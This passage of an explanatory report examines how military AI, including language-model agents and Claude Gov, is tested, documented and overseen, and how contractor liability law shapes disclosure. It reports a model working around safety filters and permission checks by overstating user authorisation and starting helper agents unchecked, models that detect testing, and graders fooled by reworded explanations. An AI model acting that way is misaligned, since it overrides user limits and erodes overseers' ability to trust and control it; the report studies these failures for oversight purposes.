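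No number of random trials can rule out a failure that an enemy is looking for. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a million defeats the software. A random test of 30,000 patterns has about a 3% chance of including one that does, but an enemy who finds such a pattern can paint it on every vehicle. Testers therefore also have to search for failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. If they find none, they have learned only that they could not find one with the time and tools they had.

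Language models may also behave differently in testing than in use, because some now detect signs that they are being tested.

### How a developer can inflate a score

Buyers often set a minimum accuracy, and developers have many ways to reach it without improving the software. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) call this probability hacking in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* and illustrate it with two invented cases about radar software that detects small drones.

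In the first case, a start-up wins a public tender because its software scores best in both cities and countryside. The start-up doesn't mention that all its data came from fixed-wing drones. At a large public event, attackers use a drone with rotors, and the software misses it. Nobody intended to deceive the buyer, but the score seemed to apply to more types of drone than it did.

In the second case, an army requires 85% accuracy, and the manufacturer delivers software that meets the threshold. But the software has learned only from data collected under clear skies and over dry ground, and an employee has altered the data to raise the score. When the army asks how the model was developed, the manufacturer refuses to answer, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm later makes the system trigger too early, the commander fires at the wrong moment, and the attackers destroy the base.

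Janssens and Middeldorp blame the manipulation for the loss of the base, but missing bad-weather data could have caused the loss even if every employee had been honest.

Developers can inflate a score in at least three ways, none of which requires changing a single result:

- They can leave out hard cases. Suppose software gets 88% of 900 clear-weather images right and 40% of 100 bad-weather images. Its overall score is 83%, which fails an 85% threshold. If the developer decides that the bad-weather images are "unrepresentative" and drops them, the score is 88%.
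- They can test many versions and report the best. Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 100 images. There is about a 75% chance that at least one scores 85% or more by luck.
- They can choose a flattering measure. The detector in Section 2's first column had an accuracy of 98%, but only 31% of its launcher labels were correct.

Janssens and Middeldorp propose that developers register their research design in advance, including the data they will use and any later updates. They consider this necessary because manipulation is very difficult, or even impossible, to discover afterwards. Their cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how often manipulation happens. Registration would let a buyer compare the plan with the reported results, which would make it harder for a developer to drop bad-weather images quietly, but it wouldn't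 stop an employee from falsifying data. A buyer can also protect itself by using its own test cases, provided it keeps them secret and doesn't let the developer keep trying until a version passes.

They also argue that commanders can't review a model's outputs in real time and so must be able to trust them "blindly". The sample sizes above make that hard to accept. Even an honest and well-designed test of a few hundred cases can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, and its results apply only to the conditions tested.

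### Systems that change after the test

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. An agent is a language model with tools and memory that works towards a goal in many steps, rather than answering one question at a time. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

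In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether current methods can support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system, and found eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents.

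| Testers assume that | Agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Agents devise new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| They know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | Tools, databases and other agents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
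| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes even when the software version does not |
| The objective stays the same | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that work separately also work predictably together | Agents pass one another free text, and errors spread with it |
| An operator can supervise the system | Agents are opaque and fast, and one person may have to watch many |

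One example shows why sampling by class can fail. An agent that manages forces proposes two transfers. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the second removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" might check the first and assume that the second is fine too.

Memory can also change how a system behaves after testing. For example, a system might keep the picture of ships at sea up to date from one watch to the next. Over time it stores its own guesses along with the observations, and the officer starting a shift can't tell which is which. The system may now behave differently from what the testers saw, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has installed a new version.

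The formula 3/n is also unreliable here, because it requires independent trials of an unchanging system. A tester can meet those conditions by resetting the agent's memory before every run, but the results would then apply only to an agent with an empty memory, and no headquarters will be using such an agent after the first day.

Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims that testers can support. A developer would state one role in which an agent can be trusted, such as proposing supply routes, and the conditions that apply, rather than calling the agent reliable. Testers would grade the whole sequence of actions, since an acceptable final plan may rest on an unsafe step. They would also run the same task repeatedly, with the model, tools and starting memory held constant, to measure how much the results vary. Without that measurement, nobody can tell later whether an agent's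 behaviour has changed or is varying as usual.

Some actions are too dangerous to rely on testing a sample of cases. For these, a separate program can check each proposed action against fixed rules and block it if it breaks one, for example by lacking a required authorisation. This works only for rules that someone can write precisely. A program can easily check that an officer has approved an order before it is sent, but it can't easily check that the order follows the commander's intent.

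The remaining checks happen after deployment. A headquarters could keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, give it some of the same live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. It would also retest the whole group of agents whenever one joined or left. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs from two models combined 43% of the time, but from each model alone less than 3% of the time. Where no test can provide evidence, Richard and colleagues want the approval to have an expiry condition and a named person responsible for the remaining risk.

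Some of these methods are still weak. Grading long sequences by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use another language model to do it. In one study, rewriting an agent's explanation without changing its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. This suggests that such graders are useful for finding cases a person should review, but are a poor basis for certification.

The paper is an analysis of documents, not an experiment. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may already do some of what they recommend, and that the methods they borrow from other fields are untested in military command. They also leave out remedies for the eighth assumption, human supervision, because that would require studies of people. Section 4 suggests this is a large omission.

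### Ten Pentagon projects and their own guidelines

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of how the Pentagon applies its policy on "responsible AI". According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the policy grew out of ethical principles adopted in 2020, and a 2021 memorandum added six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are not binding rules, though the department has signalled that its offices should implement them (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

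The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and support for tactical decisions.

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The other seven said someone would.

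The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because any serious test of target-recognition software should find some risks. The four teams that identified none may have looked less carefully, or had lower-risk or less advanced projects. The third figure is more worrying, because monitoring is the main way to discover that conditions have changed since the test. If developers don't know whether anyone will monitor a system, they may not have designed it to record the data that monitoring requires.

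The survey is small, and the auditors caution that it can't show how common these problems are across the department. In February 2026, officials counted 378 AI uses and thought the true number was higher. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), although the project summaries include information up to March 2026. The answers therefore can't show the effect of the faster AI strategy that the Pentagon adopted in January 2026.

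Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. But few people were available to help them. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council for discussing responsible-AI problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of the ten organisations said collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the pause. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing problem but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

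### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and failures in tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office is meant to be a check on officials who have spent years on a weapon and want it to pass. The armed services carry out the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes, judges whether the testing was adequate and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

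In May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the deployment of the best systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the order also removed most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff and that Hegseth expected to save about $300 million a year.

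GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Many of the audit's figures appear in a letter to Hegseth, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), from members of the armed services committees who want the cuts reversed. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a larger drop than in the first news reports, presumably because some posts had been vacant. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173.

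Those figures amount to about two programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards. Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". A commander can work around a known weakness, for instance by not using the software in snow, but not one that nobody has recorded.

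The staff cuts may not fully explain the shorter list, since GAO cites several factors. The published figures also do not show how many of the removed programmes involved AI. Many newer projects use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the office's list in February 2026, and GAO raised the concern that the armed services might use this route to avoid operational testing.

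The public can also see less than before. By 31 July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, according to Senator Warren's office. Congress has required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

Some of the testing system's problems have causes other than the staff cuts. The auditors' December 2025 report, which covers testing policy and not the cuts, compares the Pentagon's rules with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases include some of these practices, but its rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely don't. Testers often join after the main design decisions, when faults are expensive to fix.

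GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon argues that waiting also carries risks. Department of War (2026), the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January, says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth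 said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

There are good reasons to field software early. The auditors found in 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, while a language model can be out of date within months. Old software and tired analysts also make mistakes. Some faults appear only in the field, as Maven's trouble with snow did in Ukraine (see Section 2), so developers can't fix them earlier. The strategy calls for continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days.

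A simple example shows when the argument works. Suppose a headquarters processes 1,000 records a day with a model that gets 4% of them wrong, and a new model would probably get only 2% wrong. If it does, each day of delay adds 20 errors, and a 60-day test adds 1,200. But the new model might handle military records much worse than expected and get 30% wrong. If the chance of that is more than about 7%, switching without a test increases errors on average.

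The headquarters could run a short test instead of a 60-day one or none at all. On 100 test records, the bad model would get about 30 wrong and the good one about two. At ten minutes per record, two analysts could check the results in roughly a day. Since a test this short can find gross failures, the need for speed is a poor reason to skip it.

The 30-day target is much harder to reconcile with gathering evidence about rare failures. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in that time would take 1,000 trials a day without a failure, and the count would start again with the next model. Drafting routine reports doesn't require such a low rate, because a person can correct the draft. An error that leads to a strike can't be undone, so the same deadline makes less sense for targeting.

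Testing probably does not cause most of the delay, either. GAO argues that tests often reveal problems that began with over-optimistic plans about what a weapon would do and when. If so, cutting tests would hide the cause of the delay without removing it. GAO prefers early and repeated testing, which is meant to speed up development. The Pentagon's responsible-AI policy was also meant to speed things up, because troops adopt software more readily when they have grounds to trust it.

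The strategy requires officials to track how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. It doesn't mention error rates. Usage can rise because a tool is fast and pleasant to work with, even if its answers are wrong.

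## What do developers document, and what can the buyer see?

The large AI companies publish a great deal about their models, and some of it would help a headquarters choose a model or set one up. An officer who wants to know how often a model is wrong could start there, but most of the published tests cover the versions sold to the public, doing civilian work. Once a model is on a classified network, its developer may get no information about how it performs.

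### From datasheets to system cards

Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that list operating temperatures, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed similar documents for training data, in which the people who build a dataset would answer a standard set of questions about why they collected it, what it contains, who labelled it and which uses to avoid. A datasheet for Maven's early images could have recorded how many showed snow.

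Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues extended the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that lists a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses and test results. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, instruments and environments, since a face detector may do worse with some cameras or in poor light. For software that recognises launchers, the card would give recall and the false-positive rate for each sensor and type of weather.

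System cards are longer and cover a model together with the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and some now run to more than 200 pages. The extra length doesn't necessarily help a military buyer, because people use a language model for so many tasks (see Section 3) that its developer has to choose which to measure.

### What the 2026 system cards cover

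Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is a good example of what developers choose to document. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The card has headings for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, child safety, elections, the model's own welfare, and tests of legal, medical and office work. It has no heading for military use, targeting or Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national-security users.

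Some of the results would still interest a military staff:

- When Mythos 5.1 had to answer factual questions without looking anything up, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and also more incorrect ones. An analyst whose file gives no occupancy figure needs a model that declines (see Section 3).
- Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A headquarters would therefore have to check an officer's authority to approve a strike outside the model.
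- Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases, together with some in which it started helper agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a platform producing 100,000 outputs a day could have nearly ten a day.

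Each of these results gives military testers something specific to look for. None is an error rate for targeting, though, and Anthropic's staff do different work from a targeting cell.

OpenAI and Google have made similar choices. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include one on health and none on military work. Under avoiding deception, they describe a test with a broken search tool, which is close to the problem of a search that misses the page about a clinic (see Section 3). In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For misuse, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these categories includes errors such as mistaking a lorry for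 a launcher.

The companies also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), 69 days after the date on the 5.1 card. The 5.2 card seems to have much the same structure, judging by the chapters that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card came 75 days after its GPT-6 Astra card. Google announced a newer model within weeks of its Argon report (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Buyers therefore have to check that a card covers the version they are running.

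### When the military version is a different product

Some of what a military planner needs from a model counts as misuse in a system card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests for help with planning a violent attack. That is reassuring when the public uses the model, but a military staff planning a lawful attack may find it less useful. If the military version is trained differently, the result may not apply to it.

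The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

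The order, dated 27 August, also describes how Claude Gov differs from the commercial product. The commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score and can't affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy for military customers allowed more uses, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon therefore can't use test results that depend on the commercial safeguards to predict how Claude Gov will behave.

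### Why a general error rate does not transfer

Even a very good published error rate may be wrong for a particular buyer, because the overall rate depends on the mix of work. Suppose a model handles several types of document. Its overall error rate E is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

where w is the share of the work that each type makes up, and e is the model's error rate on that type. The table uses invented figures for a civilian office and a military headquarters.

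| Type of document | Error rate | Share of office work | Share of headquarters work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English text | 1% | 90% | 30% |
| Scanned pages | 4% | 8% | 30% |
| Intercepts in several languages | 12% | 2% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The model is the same in both places, but the headquarters gets about four times as many errors. A developer with suitable documents can measure the error rates but doesn't know the headquarters' mix of work, while the headquarters knows the mix but may not have the error rates. If nobody has tested the model on intercepts, the headquarters' overall error rate can only be narrowed to between 1.5% and 41.5%.

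Anthropic breaks some results down this way, reporting resistance to hidden instructions separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. It also notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Breaking results down further would be harder because real intercepts are secret, so the company would have to test on imitations. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 9 September to clarify that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Buyers should apply the same caution to any system card result that shows no failures.

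Buyers also need to know what data the model was trained and tested on. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne of the US Air Force and Bailey of the National Intelligence University propose five criteria for judging whether military AI is ready for use. One is "data readiness", which means that the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the mission. Browne and Bailey point out that the Pentagon's usual nine-step scale of technical maturity does not cover this. A prototype can reach step seven by working in an operational setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

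An assessor could check a vehicle detector's data readiness against a list of sensors, angles and weather. Anthropic's public description of Claude's training data is too general for this kind of check. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but doesn't give the number of military reports or Persian-language documents. Browne and Bailey want contracts to include terms on performance and data rights, so that a military isn't left with a model it can't inspect.

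### Companies the transparency index leaves out

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. The first ten companies averaged 37 points out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) covers 13 companies, again on 100 indicators, but the researchers made several indicators more demanding, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

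The index is a rough guide for a military buyer at best. One of the original indicators was whether a company discloses the wages it pays for data work, which matters for other reasons but has little to do with whether a model can summarise a target file. The models are also old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The index covers 13 developers of general-purpose models, so it leaves out firms that turn such models into military products, such as Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril.

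A low public score also doesn't prove that the buyer is uninformed. *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which the non-profit considers insufficient for public trust. But a weapons maker has a good reason to keep some figures private. If it published its detector's recall for each type of camouflage net, an enemy could choose the net that best evades detection. For targeting, the important thing is that the figures reach the people who rely on the software, and the lawsuit over Claude provides unusually detailed evidence about whether they do.

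### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The court explained how this arrangement worked in its order, which found most of the government's sanctions against Anthropic unlawful. Neither side disputed these facts.

Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving it for use. The evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise this work, though it responded to feedback and requests.

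After deployment, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude, alter the model, or shut it down. It also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was purely a contract term. Claude Gov's monitor recorded risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't read them. The scores would have given limited help in finding errors, because they rated the prompts and not the accuracy of the answers.

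Much of this account comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an obvious interest in showing that the company couldn't interfere with military systems, but the Pentagon had an equally strong interest in contradicting him and didn't. Its lawyers even relied on his description of the testing. The court's account is therefore good evidence of how the parties divided the work, but it contains no test results, so it doesn't show how well Claude performed.

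Anthropic learned about Claude's performance mainly from what its customers chose to report. Ramasamy stated that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, the company "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. That may well be true, but such feedback is weak evidence of reliability, because users can report that a tool is slow or refuses a request, but not an omission they haven't noticed.

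Secrecy explains only part of this. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In principle, cleared employees could have examined failed prompts with Pentagon staff. Claude also had federal approvals for cloud security, but these concern how well a system protects information and are not evidence of its accuracy.

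### A model that stays the same can still get worse

In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in a memorandum that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". But undisputed evidence shows that a deployed Claude model is static, and that Anthropic can change its behaviour only by training a new model to replace it, which the Pentagon then tests.

A static model can still make more mistakes over time because of distribution shift (see Section 2), for instance when the enemy adopts new code words. The integrator may also rewrite the instructions that accompany every prompt, or connect a new database. Anthropic would not see any of these changes, and the Pentagon would see them but might not know which were likely to cause problems for this model.

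The government's lawyers later focused on a different risk, that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. The court found no reason to suspect Anthropic of this and said that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip in unwanted functions without detection. A buyer can't fully rule this out by testing, whether the model is Claude or one of those that replaced it, because random tests are poor at finding behaviour that only a rare input triggers (see Section 5).

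### Who knows what

Under an arrangement like the one for Claude Gov, each party can answer different questions about the same product. The table is simplified, and a good contract could change several of its entries.

| Question | Developer | Integrator | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was in the training data? | Yes | No | No |
| Which kinds of mistake does the model tend to make? | Yes, in general use | From its own tests | From its own tests |
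| Which instructions, databases and tools does the model have? | No | Yes | In part |
| What do users ask, and what does the model answer? | No | Only with access to the records | Yes |
| Was the answer correct? | No | No | Only if someone checks |

Suppose an analyst notices that summaries of target files keep leaving out clinics. She has the files and the summaries, but she can't tell why this is happening. The integrator can check whether the search tool retrieved the right pages and whether an instruction such as "list only military features" made the model omit the clinics. If neither is the cause, the model itself may be at fault. The developer could test the model on hundreds of similar files, but it can't see the originals.

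The analyst could get around this by writing an unclassified imitation, with an invented town and the same layout, and checking that it produces the same error. The developer could then use it to test the current model and the next one. This takes some work, and someone has to be responsible for it. If nobody does it, the analyst will probably learn to look for clinics herself, and her replacement will have to discover the problem again.

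Each party may also assume that someone else is checking. Some staff reportedly thought Maven was checking before the strike on the school in Minab (see Section 4). Knowing more about the language model would not have corrected that misunderstanding, because it was about what the whole product did.

Some information may not exist anywhere. Browne and Bailey note that even developers often can't trace why a large neural network produced a particular output. Nothing public suggests that anyone has measured how often the complete product, including its model, instructions and databases, is wrong in real use. The Pentagon may hold classified figures from its evaluations, but it ran those tests before the model went into service, using prompts that imitated real work.

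Only the Pentagon can measure this, because it has both the questions and the answers. Suppose it picked 500 of Maven's summaries at random and had analysts compare each one with its source file. At ten minutes each, that would take 83 hours. If 25 summaries had serious errors, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. The analysts would notice if the model had left out a clinic that was in the file. They would need an independent source to discover that a building listed in the file as a barracks was a school (see Section 4).

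## What does the law require developers to tell a government buyer?

No general American law requires a developer to tell the Pentagon everything it knows about a model's errors. A developer must supply whatever its contract calls for, and it must not mislead the government to get paid. Beyond that, the law mostly gives developers incentives to disclose. The best-known incentive, which comes from a case about a helicopter crash, protects firms from some lawsuits if they have warned the government.

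### A helicopter hatch and three conditions

David Boyle, a US Marine copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned inside his helicopter. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a military contractor escapes liability for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

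- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness. Nobody can sue the government over such a choice. If people could sue the contractor instead, the contractor would raise its prices and the government would end up paying. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature in question.

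Scalia added the third condition because a contractor might otherwise hide a risk, since reporting it could disrupt the contract while staying silent would bring no liability. A contractor that does not warn the government loses the defence if someone sues, but *Boyle* creates no duty to warn and sets no penalty for the silence itself.

### Why the rule rewards warning but not looking

The third condition applies only to dangers the supplier knows about. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that the defence would cover even a blatant defect "so long as the contractor missed it".

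For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's software has a serious defect, and a $1 million test would find it. Reporting and fixing the defect would cost $10 million. If the defect stays in the product, there is a 30% chance of a lawsuit that costs the developer $100 million, unless the *Boyle* defence applies. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, assuming that without the defence the developer is liable even for a defect it missed.

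| Developer's choice | With the *Boyle* defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then report and fix any defect | $3 million | $3 million |
| Test, then hide any defect | $7 million | $7 million |
| Don't test | $0 | $6 million |

Under the government contractor defence, a developer that has found a defect is better off reporting it, as Scalia intended. But the defence also makes not looking for defects the cheapest choice, when testing would otherwise be cheaper.

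Real developers have other reasons to test. They want the next contract, the buyer may run its own trials, and the contract may require tests. Scalia limited the condition to known dangers because he thought a stricter rule would deter contractors from helping with designs. Under the rule he had considered, a contractor with a substantial part in the design would have had to warn of its risks and point out safer alternatives. He thought contractors could then be held liable unless they identified every defect. That concern applies to AI too, since no developer can find every failure in a language model.

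### Why learned software fits the test badly

No official can approve the millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network the way one can approve an engineer's drawing of a hatch, so a buyer usually specifies the result it wants. Scalia wrote that the defence would generally not apply when the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, or when it orders stock helicopters by model number. A contract for "software with 90% recall" resembles the air conditioner order, and a subscription to a commercial language model resembles the helicopter order.

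The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this narrow reading in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was severely injured when a Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The justices voted six to three to let Hencely's suit go ahead. The majority read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the suit challenges.

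The defence was already controversial because no statute creates it. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), a law review article, reports that many critics have found the defence inconsistent with Scalia's usual opposition to judge-made law. It is also unclear how far the defence covers services. *Boyle* was about goods, but *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, an analysis written before *Hencely*, reports that some lower courts had extended the defence to service contracts. This matters because officials at several agencies told government auditors that they often buy AI as a service.

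The developer of a general-purpose model may therefore fall in the right-hand column of the table more often than a helicopter maker does. That gives the developer more reason to test, provided the people its product might harm can sue.

It is also harder to judge whether software conforms to its specification. A hatch either matches the drawing or doesn't, but software that finds 90% of launchers in the acceptance test may find 60% in snow. If the specification gives one overall figure, the buyer and developer can argue about whether the software met it. If it gave a separate error rate for each sensor and type of weather, the buyer would know what to expect, and the developer could show that an official had considered and accepted the risk.

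The warning condition also raises the question of how specific a warning must be. The Pentagon already knows that language models make mistakes, so it would learn nothing new from a warning that "outputs may be inaccurate." It would learn something new from a warning that the model often leaves clinics out of summaries. A developer that had found this problem but gave only the general warning would have a weak claim to have met the condition.

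*The Dual-Use AI Boom*, an online legal analysis, argues that all three conditions are harder to meet for AI, partly because the contractor usually understands the failure modes better than the customer. That was only partly true of Claude Gov, because Anthropic knew the model's general tendencies but could not see how the Pentagon used it (see Section 6). Supply chains add to the difficulty because an integrator may not pass on a developer's warning. The government would then still not know of the danger, and a court would have to decide which firm, if either, keeps the defence.

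### Why people harmed in combat can rarely sue

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Relatives of the dead sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system, arguing that design defects had contributed to the mistake.

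The plaintiffs lost their claims against both the government and the manufacturers in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The government is immune from claims that arise from combat in time of war, and the judges held that this did not require a declared war. The manufacturers had no such immunity, but the judges ruled that in wartime "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to people against whom the military directs force in an authorised action, and that allowing a suit against the manufacturers would create that duty indirectly.

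*Koohi* gives a developer no incentive to warn anyone, whereas under *Boyle* a contractor's protection depends on what it told the government. The companies in *Koohi* owed the passengers no duty of care, so the outcome would have been the same if they had known of a serious defect in Aegis and kept quiet.

*Hencely* may have weakened that protection. The majority wrote that even if the federal interest in combat can block a claim, it does so only when the suit challenges what can reasonably count as the military's own conduct or decision. The majority did not mention *Koohi*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ...* (2026) names two other appeals courts whose broader tests no longer stand.

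Suppose parents of children killed at the school in Minab sued a software company in California. The company would argue that the military chose the target and fired the missiles. The parents could reply that they were suing over the company's failure to report a known defect, which was not a military officer's decision. They could also point out that the judges in *Koohi* relied partly on the facts that the flight had left a joint civilian and military airport, was near a combat zone and had not communicated its civilian status. No court has settled which argument wins after *Hencely*, and the parents would first have to prove that software contributed to the strike.

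Soldiers can't sue the government over injuries from their service, but they can sue a contractor unless *Boyle* or a similar rule protects it. A soldier injured because targeting software mistook a friendly vehicle for an enemy one might therefore get further with a lawsuit than a civilian injured by the same error.

Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defence contractors will reconsider their prices and how they handle risk. Congress could also change the law, either by protecting contractors from liability in combat or by stating clearly that they are liable.

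### Bills, acceptance and hidden defects

The government has stronger remedies than the people its weapons injure. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or causes another firm to submit one, owes the government three times its losses plus penalties. A model developer can therefore be liable even if only the integrator bills the government. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

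"Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth, which partly corrects the incentive to avoid testing. A developer that avoided testing its software in snow, but invoices for it as "tested in all weathers", can't defend itself by saying it didn't know how the software would perform in snow.

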